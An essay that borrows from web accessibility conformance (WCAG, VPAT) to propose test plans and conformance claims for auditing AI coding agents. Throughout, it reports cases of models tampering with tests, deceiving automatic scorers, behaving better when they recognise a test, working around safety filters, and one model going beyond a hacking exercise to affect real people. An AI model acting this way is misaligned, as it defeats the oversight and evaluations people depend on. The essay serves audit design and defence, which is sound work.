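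The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of questions and notes and then named ten possible flaws. It succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which had a helper model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 per cent.

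The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged across the tools, it caught 51.3 per cent of the easiest models, which had learned the flaw from documents describing their behaviour. It caught only 22.2 per cent of the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then gone through the stronger training against confessing. On these hardest models, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone.

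More information did not always help the investigator. On models with the R1-like flaw, a tool that reads a model's internal activity detected signals about the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another trial, the investigator could read reports from Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations and tests how another responds. Its overall success fell to 30.9 per cent, partly because it pursued Petri's suggestions and neglected its own questions.

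Human teams have played similar games. In one by Marks and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found a planted objective. In another, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), access to models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. These games involved too few teams to establish whether people are better than the investigator.

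The hit rate depends on which faults the researchers chose, as it did with the British government's page of planted accessibility barriers. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that a flaw planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary development. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when they used it, and a current model would probably find more flaws.

A more serious limitation for auditors is that the scoring let an investigator succeed with nine wrong guesses and one right one. Every target also had a planted flaw, so the experiment didn't measure how often investigators raise false alarms on sound models. An auditor can use such an agent to produce leads for people to check, but can't treat its failure to find anything as evidence that a model is sound.

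### How well models and people judge harm

For *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), two people separately labelled 200 AI responses as harmful or harmless, using the same published hazard categories. One of them could not judge seven responses, and the two disagreed on 29 of the other 193 (85 per cent agreement). A client who hired only one of them would not know which responses were disputed.

The researchers also tested AI judges on the same responses. Ten of the harmful ones were "confident misses", which an automated judge had wrongly rated as clearly safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Among the responses the first judge had rated as uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful ones but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. These results suggest that people should review a sample of the software's confident ratings as well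 as its uncertain ones, even though this costs more, because a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

An overall agreement rate can conceal this kind of failure. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge matched a human's labels for safety risk 72.2 per cent of the time but recognised none of the 11 risky cases. A judge that answered "no risk" every time would have matched 79.6 per cent of the labels. The same person wrote the test items and labelled them, so some labels may be wrong. Comparing any grader with one that never finds a risk is still a useful check.

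Some audit questions require broader judgement, such as whether a developer's plan for reducing a risk is any good. The nearest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals and models were then asked which of two proposals was better. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

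The range of uncertainty for each model is about ten points either way, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Researchers working alone had an estimated agreement of only 53 per cent. This rose to 68 per cent after they had discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. It reached 77 per cent when the set was restricted to pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The experts therefore agreed fairly well on the pairs that were easiest to tell apart. An audit can't discard the difficult cases, which is a good reason to limit R3 to whether a decision took place, rather than whether it was wise.

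Models can flag problems that experts miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares expert and automated reviews of test sets for AI agents. In one task, the reference solution dropped two biological samples that the instructions had not mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the expert review did not, probably because the author of the solution knew why they were dropped. An AI reviewer would therefore be useful even where people must make the final judgment, provided it records its findings separately.

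### Attacks on safeguards

Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. In Gray Swan's public contests, people defeated all the agents they attacked, and 15 to 50 per cent of the attacks also worked on other models. A later contest tested whether hidden instructions in the material an agent reads could hijack it. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan sells protection against such attacks, but the developers of several of the models helped design the later contest.

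Individual attackers vary a great deal. In the company's November 2026 contest, 1,179 of 4,508 participants, or 26 per cent, got past a safeguard at least once. They sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. An auditor who hired one participant at random would have had about a 74 per cent chance of choosing someone who never got past a safeguard. With ten participants, the chance that all would fail is about 5 per cent (0.74^10). This is only a rough argument for R2's ten teams, because professional teams should do better than these volunteers, and the volunteers could choose among 26 models.

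AI models playing the attackers can try far more variations than people can, and any attack that succeeds reveals a real failure of the safeguards. Failed attacks are weaker evidence that the safeguards work. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing auditing models either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic. The attacking model's safety training can therefore make the target look safer than it is.

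SecureBio's biology assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), shows what specialists can do with good access. The work took 18 days, from first access on 26 October to a final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one with the outer safety filters turned off and one with no biological safeguards at all. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one benchmark, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

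The complete product had kept refusing all of those requests, so a tester with an ordinary customer account would have missed the problem. The problem mattered because only the filters were stopping the requests, and an attacker who got past them would have met little further resistance. R2 should adopt this arrangement for its expert teams. The pass or fail result would still depend on the complete product, but the auditor would also report how each layer performed without the others.

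Judging whether a team received serious help is easier in cybersecurity than in biology, because the team can try the attack on a test system and software can confirm whether it worked. People then have to decide how much the agent contributed. They should judge this without knowing which teams had the agent, as far as the logs allow, because an expert who expects the agent to be dangerous may overestimate its contribution.

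### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify already combines software tests with checks of a company's procedures. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched it in 2022 and released the software as open source in 2023. The framework has 11 principles, including transparency, safety, accountability and human oversight. The software tests the model on three of them (fairness, explainability and robustness). The company answers questions about its processes for all 11 and identifies supporting documents.

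This division would suit R1 and R3, since one concerns a system's behaviour and the other a company's conduct. AI Verify's original software was built for conventional models that classify or predict, and could not have tested a coding agent. In 2024 the foundation that maintains AI Verify added a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, which tests language models with benchmarks and attacks.

AI Verify sets no pass mark, and companies can run the tests and answer the process questions themselves. This makes it easy to adopt and useful to a company that wants to find its own weaknesses. For R3, it would have the same problem as an assertion in the WCAG 3 draft, because a developer could submit a procedure as evidence without having followed it.

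### A test plan for R1 to R3

The plan below applies to one version of the invented coding agent. The numbers are illustrative, as they were in the draft rules.

| Requirement | Method | Tester | Sample | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no tampering with tests | Compare test files, run an untouched copy of the tests, and have a model search every log for other shortcuts | Software for all runs; two people separately for every flagged run, with a third to settle disputes | 1,000 different tasks in each set at baseline, about 3,400 at enhanced; people also read 200 unflagged runs | The upper bound on the tampering rate in either set reaches the ceiling |
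| R2: safeguards against serious cyberattacks | Automated attacks first, then expert attacks on the complete product and on its separate layers | Outside security specialists; software confirms which attack steps worked | Ten teams with the agent and ten without; 100 hours per team at baseline, 2,000 at enhanced | Any team or automated attack obtains serious help from the complete product |
| R3: procedure for halting a release | Read the procedure, match approvals to release dates, and interview staff | Two auditors; software may sort records and flag missing dates | Every release in the period, internal ones included; the person who decided and someone who carried out the release | No written procedure, or a release without a required decision or against it |

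The R1 test also has to allow for tampering that the software misses. Before grading begins, the auditor can mix in 100 logs containing known tampering, some of it well hidden. If the software catches 90 of them, the auditor divides the upper bound by 0.9. Three confirmed cases in 1,000 runs give an upper bound of about 0.78 per cent, or 0.86 per cent after the correction, and the agent passes at baseline. Four cases give 0.92 per cent, or 1.02 per cent after the correction, and the agent fails. The correction also raises the number of clean runs needed at the enhanced level from about 3,000 to more than 3,300.

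The planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the correction less accurate, so people also read 200 runs that the software passed. If they find a new form of tampering, the auditor should add it to the software's instructions and grade all the logs again. The agent must also have no access to the grader. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 exchanged thousands of messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

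An agent never passes R2 on automated attacks alone. If all of those attacks fail, the experts can start with the harder work. If the experts get help from a single layer but not from the complete product, the agent passes. The report then describes the weakness in general terms, and the developer receives the details privately.

R3 needs a third possible result, "can't tell", for when a developer can't produce the records of a decision. Staff may remember the decision clearly, and their accounts can help explain a gap in the records, but they shouldn't replace the records because people who approved a release have an obvious motive to say they did so on time.

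Under this plan, R2 takes far more human time than R1. If the software flags 140 of R1's 2,000 baseline runs, two people will each read 340 runs, including the unflagged sample. At 20 minutes a run, that takes about 230 hours. The R2 baseline takes 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year, and the enhanced level takes 40,000, or about 20 years. The few hundred specialists in Brundage and colleagues' estimate could not do this for every new model. Auditors could save time by reusing the results from the teams without the agent, since those don't depend on which agent is under test, until new public tools make them out of date.

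## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

The test plan for the coding agent assumes that the agent behaves in an audit as it does for customers. Accessibility testers can usually assume this of a web page too. Even the page that Matuzović built to get a perfect Lighthouse score was the same for the checker as for every other visitor. But an AI model may behave differently when it picks up signs of a test, and its developer may have trained it on tasks similar to those in the audit. After the audit, attackers keep looking for ways past the safeguards, and customers connect tools that the auditor never tried.

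### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, lists it among the new difficulties for safety testing because some models can tell the difference and change their behaviour accordingly. Researchers and developers have since published rates of evaluation awareness for particular models.

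*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 conversations and coding sessions from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, GPT-5.4 scored 0.83, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.89. The newest model tested from each company did best, and those companies have since released stronger models.

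Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real conversations came from public collections and may not resemble a developer's own traffic. Some of the apparent recognition may also be a response to writing style, since 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real sessions depended on which model wrote the replies.

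Before release, developers measure models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company also examined internal activity, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of behaviour, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activity links awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. In the results quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

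cheema objects that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair. The choice in question might be whether to help with a crime, or only whether to remark that the situation looks artificial. An auditor can't convert 43 per cent into a correction for any other result.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Several findings suggest that recognising a test often makes little difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Anthropic describes the effects in Sonnet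 5 as modest so far.

Other results are less reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse when Anthropic suppressed its internal signals of test awareness, though deception changed little. peralice gave models a task with a planted shortcut and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

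This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Explicitly announcing a test might also act as an instruction to be careful, which is different from a model suspecting on its own that it is being tested. But the contrast between two successive versions is a reason not to assume that a new model will be as unaffected by tests as the last one.

Recognition could easily decide an audit of R1. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of the auditor's tasks as tests and never tampers in those, but tampers at a rate p in all other work, including everything it does for customers. The auditor will measure a rate of

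m = (1 − r)p

If r is 80 per cent and p is 2 per cent, the measured rate is about 0.4 per cent. Under the test plan, an agent passes at baseline if there are no more than three confirmed cases in a set of 1,000 tasks. This agent would pass more than 40 per cent of the time, even if the software missed no cases. An agent that tampered on 2 per cent of tasks throughout would average 20 cases and almost never pass.

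An auditor can check whether a model behaves differently under test by running two matched sets of tasks, one with obvious signs of a test and one drawn from real work with those signs removed. With a little over 700 runs in each set, the auditor would detect a difference between rates of 0.4 per cent and 2 per cent about four times in five. If the rates differ, the audit should use the higher one. Matching rates are harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both sets as tests. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score beside each result, which would at least let readers judge how likely that is.

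Planted shortcuts could make the problem worse, because they may be the easiest traps for a model to recognise. peralice found that Fable 5.2 didn't exploit most of them, yet seemed to exploit accidental weaknesses in graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. R1 therefore needs some tasks with accidental flaws, even though people will have to read more of the logs.

Sometimes the right result is "can't tell", which W3C's ACT format already allows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results would be unreliable. A scheme that allowed only "pass" and "fail" would have pushed that evaluator to give a verdict it couldn't support.

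### Training towards known tests

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well models fix software. Its 500 problems come from real bugs in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests determine whether the model's own fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems.

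OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified eighteen months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs, for example for not using a function name that the description never mentioned.

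OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 make up 6.2 per cent of the set, while the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, but knowing a few dozen problems in advance could raise a score by as much as half a year of apparent progress.

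This can happen without anyone cheating, because the projects are public and developers train their models on public code. The evidence shows that the models were exposed to the projects, but not whether anyone intended it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. On that estimate, only about 70 per cent of the problems were sound, so the best model must have passed broken problems amounting to at least a tenth of the set. This was possible partly because some of the hidden tests accepted incomplete repairs.

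W3C can publish WCAG's criteria and examples for every ACT rule with much less harm than an AI auditor would cause by publishing its test tasks. A site owner who studies the rule on image descriptions and then writes good ones helps blind customers. But a coding agent that has memorised the answers to an auditor's 1,000 tasks is no more useful or honest when a customer gives it a different task. The standard should therefore publish the text of R1 and keep the tasks private.

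An auditor who runs private test tasks through the developer's own service reveals them to the developer. Contracts can forbid the developer to keep them, but the auditor should also write new tasks for each audit and compare the results with those on the old ones. If an agent tampers in 2 of 1,000 old tasks and 15 of 1,000 new ones, the second figure is the better guide to what customers will experience.

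A developer that never sees the auditor's tasks may still train on thousands of similar ones of its own. This can be proper, since R1 should encourage developers to train agents not to tamper. But the agent may learn to behave well only on familiar types of task. Varying the audit tasks will expose some of this, but the auditor can't know which variations a customer will introduce.

### Attackers who adapt after the audit

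Once a developer removes a keyboard trap, the problem can return only if someone changes the page or the software that displays it. But people keep looking for ways past the safeguards in R2 after the expert teams have left, and they can share what they find. The press release for the International AI Safety Report mentions underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools and so reduce the skill an attack requires. If such a tool included a way past the agent's safeguards, its buyers wouldn't need the 100 hours that R2 gives each team.

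A pass could quickly lose its value. For example, if there is a 5 per cent chance each month that someone publishes a working method of bypassing the safeguards, they have roughly a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.95^12). Nobody knows the true monthly figure, which will depend on how many people are trying.

Developers also adapt their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company adjusted Fable 5.1's cyber filters to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. The filters still block some harmless work because the company set a wider safety margin than it would like while it improves them. After each adjustment, the system differs from the one an auditor tested. A filter that interrupts customers less may also let more attackers through, and the expert teams' result won't show whether it does.

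Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. New releases and serious incidents would prompt a further review, with automated monitoring in between. For R2, the auditor could keep a small team of attackers working after the main audit and repeat earlier teams' successful attacks whenever the developer changes a filter.

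The auditor can also test the developer's response by reporting a working attack and recording how long the repair takes. A developer that makes the repair within hours offers better protection than one that takes a month, even if both passed R2 on the same day. But some attackers won't publish their methods, and neither the developer nor the auditor can measure the response to an attack they don't know about.

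### Abilities that the test did not bring out

A test can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper bound without more hard tasks. Based on the scores and other evidence, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

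A test's setting matters as much as its difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour, but no number of runs could have produced those effects without internet access.

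The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like how customers use agents. An auditor could build a convincing imitation of the internet, though a model might recognise it as fake.

The software around a model also affects its results. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", says that in February 2026 Epoch significantly upgraded the software it uses to run models on the problems. A score from January may therefore reflect weaker tools as well as an older model. Cheating can cause the opposite error and make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

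Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because R2 would not apply to an agent wrongly graded below High. The auditor should give the agent the best tools and the most computing time that a determined customer could afford, and grade it again when better tools appear, because the earlier test could not have included them. If the agent solves nearly every task, the auditor should report that the test did not establish an upper limit on the agent's capability.

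### The case for evidence beyond outputs

Auditors in other industries also examine organisations that may be trying to deceive them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, penetration testers and product-testing laboratories. On this view, the four problems are reasons to give AI auditors better evidence rather than to abandon the method.

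Training records would help most with tests that may have been in a model's training data. OpenAI had to infer from the models' answers which tasks they had been trained on, but an auditor with the training data could search for those tasks directly. Some developers already use such evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has sections on monitoring the training data and on the risk of contamination. However, a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases, and an auditor would need a way to confirm that the data was complete.

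A model's internal activity can reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the information in the activity. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs of test awareness that the model had not expressed.

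The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but they knew what difference to look for because they had created it.

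Like the Volkswagen road tests, data from real use records behaviour outside the laboratory. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. Few test samples would be large enough to reveal behaviour this rare. But the monitoring finds only the kinds of behaviour it can detect, and AI company staff are not typical customers. When the data comes from public use, some harm may already have happened.

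### How much of this evidence auditors can get

Outside evaluators still see much less than developers do. To assess Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of staff. It also had API access to the model for ten business days and could see the model's reasoning. METR wrote the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. This evidence is useful, but most of it came from the company under assessment.

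At least one developer has given an evaluator greater access to its internal information on one question. METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 (2026) refers readers to a later assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for which METR had much more internal information. This practice is far from widespread. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May, Apollo Research was still asking for access to models' internals because evaluation awareness was increasingly affecting tests that rely on outputs.

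Even with full access, an AI auditor would have less independent evidence than a financial auditor. A financial auditor can ask the bank whether the money in a company's accounts exists, while an AI developer usually holds the only copy of its training records and usage logs. An AAL-2 audit assumes that the developer isn't actively falsifying them, and AAL-4, which aims to rule out deception, isn't yet feasible. Nobody can read a model's internal activity as confidently as investigators could read Volkswagen's software once they had it.

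The reply therefore works better in some cases than in others. If developers released training records, auditors could largely settle whether a model had seen their tasks. A model's internal activity can already support a suspicion that it knows it is being tested, but finding no sign of this is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Usage data can reveal new attacks and unexpected abilities only after they have appeared. For R1, an auditor should accept a pass only if the test results match a sample of real use. For R2, better records can help people notice failures sooner, but not predict attackers' next method.

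These problems affect R3 less, although the developer's staff know about the audit and may follow the procedure more carefully during that time. The auditor can start with releases from before the developer agreed to the audit.

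## Writing the conformance claim

After testing, someone has to state the result in words a customer can rely on. A page can conform to WCAG without a claim, but a formal claim must include certain facts. An AI audit needs a similar list of required facts, and a way to end a claim once the system has changed too much for the old result to hold.

### The parts of a WCAG claim

W3C requires five things in a conformance claim for WCAG 2.2:

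- the date of the claim;
- the title, version and web address of the guidelines;
- the level met (A, AA or AAA);
- a short description of the pages covered, including whether subdomains count;
- the technologies the pages rely on, such as HTML or JavaScript.

The list of technologies shows visitors what their browsers must support. If it includes JavaScript, someone who blocks JavaScript can see that the claim doesn't apply to the site as they use it.

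W3C also recommends optional parts, including any criteria met beyond the claimed level, technologies the pages use but don't rely on, and the browsers and assistive technologies used in testing. It prefers a machine-readable format, so search tools can find suitable pages. An owner who displays a conformance logo is making a claim and must publish all five required parts with it.

None of the required parts covers who tested the pages or how. An owner could publish the same claim after hiring experts or after guessing, and W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2 Level AAA Conformance*, the page that explains its top-level logos, states that W3C does not verify claims. W3C's guidelines for browsers are a better model in this respect. In a draft of their second version, which Spellman posted to a mailing list, the first required part is the claimant's name. Anyone, even a journalist,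 may make a claim, but the claimant must keep it up to date.

The browser guidelines also had to deal with versions, as an AI standard would. The sample claim in W3C's *User Agent Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* (2001) is for version 2.3 of a program running on version 4.2 of an operating system, and it lists video, speech and voice input as unsupported.

### A valid claim and an invalid one

An invented theatre could publish this claim, with the web addresses written out:

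> As of 1 December 2026, every page of our main site and booking subdomain, except the archive of programmes from before 2015, meets the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2 at level AA. The pages rely on HTML, CSS and JavaScript.

The theatre may leave out the archive because a claim can cover any clearly described set of whole pages. One of W3C's examples excludes a site's archive. The claim has the right form, but the theatre couldn't support it by testing only a sample of the pages.

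A second theatre publishes this:

> Our website is 98% WCAG AA compliant, apart from the interactive seat map.

The claim lacks a date, a web address for the guidelines and a list of technologies. Without a version number, nobody can tell whether the theatre considered the nine criteria that W3C added in WCAG 2.2. The percentage is meaningless under WCAG and could refer to 54 of the 55 criteria or to 98 of every 100 pages.

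The worst fault is the exception for the seat map. An owner can exclude a page but not part of one, so the page with the map fails. Since choosing a seat is a step in buying a ticket, every other page in that process fails too. The theatre could fix this by repairing the map or adding an accessible list of seats that serves the same purpose.

### Partial conformance

W3C allows two statements for pages that fail for reasons outside the author's control. Both begin with an admission that the page does not conform.

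An author can use the statement for third-party content when a page includes customer reviews or automatically inserted advertisements. The author names the level that the page would reach without certain parts, and lists those parts so that visitors can identify them. The author can describe them as "everything we do not control" only if the page clearly marks that material. The author therefore can't claim AA while ignoring the reviews, or attribute faults to third-party content without identifying it. The second theatre probably couldn't use this statement for its seat map, even if another company made it, because the theatre chose the map and could replace it.

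The statement for language applies to a page that would conform if browsers and assistive technology supported the page's language. The author has to name the language. The statement covers only the missing support, so the author still has to describe images and label forms.

The statement on language would not suit R2 for a coding agent. A theatre can't create a screen reader for a language that has none, but the agent's developer builds the filter that misses Hungarian requests for cyberattacks. Attackers can also translate their requests, so the agent should fail R2 if its safeguards fail in any language it understands.

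### Accessibility statements and vendors' reports

People often confuse a conformance claim with an accessibility statement, which is a public page about the site owner's commitment to accessibility, the site's known problems and how to report others. UK regulations require public bodies to publish a statement that covers their conformance with WCAG (AbilityNet, 2025). The statement may include a formal conformance claim, but an owner can publish a statement even if the site fails to conform.

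Organisations that buy software usually want more detail. Many ask for a Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a form published by the technology trade association ITI. A completed VPAT is called an Accessibility Conformance Report (ACR). According to the City University of New York, vendors rate each requirement as "supports", "partially supports", "does not support" or "not applicable", and can explain the rating in another column. "Partially supports" replaced "supports with exceptions" at the request of representatives of the U.S. Access Board.

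This gives vendors a standard way to report a product that falls one criterion short of AA, which a WCAG claim doesn't provide. It also separates "not applicable" from "supports". Under WCAG, a site without videos satisfies the criteria on videos, as DfE points out. That is harmless for a website, but an AI agent that passes R2 because it is too weak to help with a cyberattack shouldn't be reported the same way as one that passed against ten expert teams.

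Vendors may fill in the template themselves, and some of their answers are wrong. A researcher compared 189 entries in reports on library databases with an automated scan and found 37 (19.6 per cent) inaccurate. The scan covered only three pages of each product, and scanning more could only have revealed more faults. It also left out everything that needs human judgement, so the error rate for whole reports is unknown. These results are more than ten years old, and the template has changed since.

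Buyers also have doubts about vendors' accessibility reports. *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, an interview study with academic librarians, accessibility specialists and procurement officers, presents them as useful but closer to marketing than to rigorous documentation. The University of Washington's libraries don't rely on the reports alone. Their *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing* describes how staff first try the product with a keyboard, then score the vendor's report and negotiate accessibility terms in the contract. A company buying a coding agent could likewise try a few tasks, but it could not repeat the tests for R2, so it would need to know much more about how the auditor reached the result.

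### What AI developers disclose

Like an ACR, a system card is usually written by the developer and can include bad results. But system cards have no common template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It found 947 different section names, with usage information alone appearing under 97 labels. A reader who can't find a fact may not know whether the developer left it out or put it under another heading.

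The nearest thing to a list of required parts is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks. The checklist has 28 items in six groups:

- the threat, what result would raise or rule out concern, and a sample question;
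- the number of questions and how people or software graded the answers;
- the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during testing, and the methods used to bring out the model's abilities;
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- a comparison with human experts, or a reason for not making one;
- the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

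The five parts of a WCAG conformance claim include little about how the testing was done. A reader can check a page's contrast without knowing how the owner checked it, but a model's score means little without the test conditions. STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a developer could meet every item with a thorough description of a bad test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of how the testers brought out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions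 that would prove its conclusions wrong.

One of their examples shows why such details matter. On a virology test where the model picked a single answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was not concealment. But a reader who saw only the equal scores would have missed the improvement.

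All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they scored reports that came out before it existed, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the average report was probably worse. The reports date from spring 2025, and newer system cards may score better or worse.

Voluntary disclosure can also decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the 23 companies asked for transparency reports agreed to provide them, compared with 14 companies the year before. A fixed list of required parts would at least make omissions easier to notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control,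 but did not publish them for Astra. If the group is right, a buyer with a checklist could have noticed that the assessments were missing.

An AI conformance claim would also have to name the version of any safety framework it cites. Otherwise, a developer could rewrite a promise without disclosing the change and still appear to have kept it. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to these frameworks.

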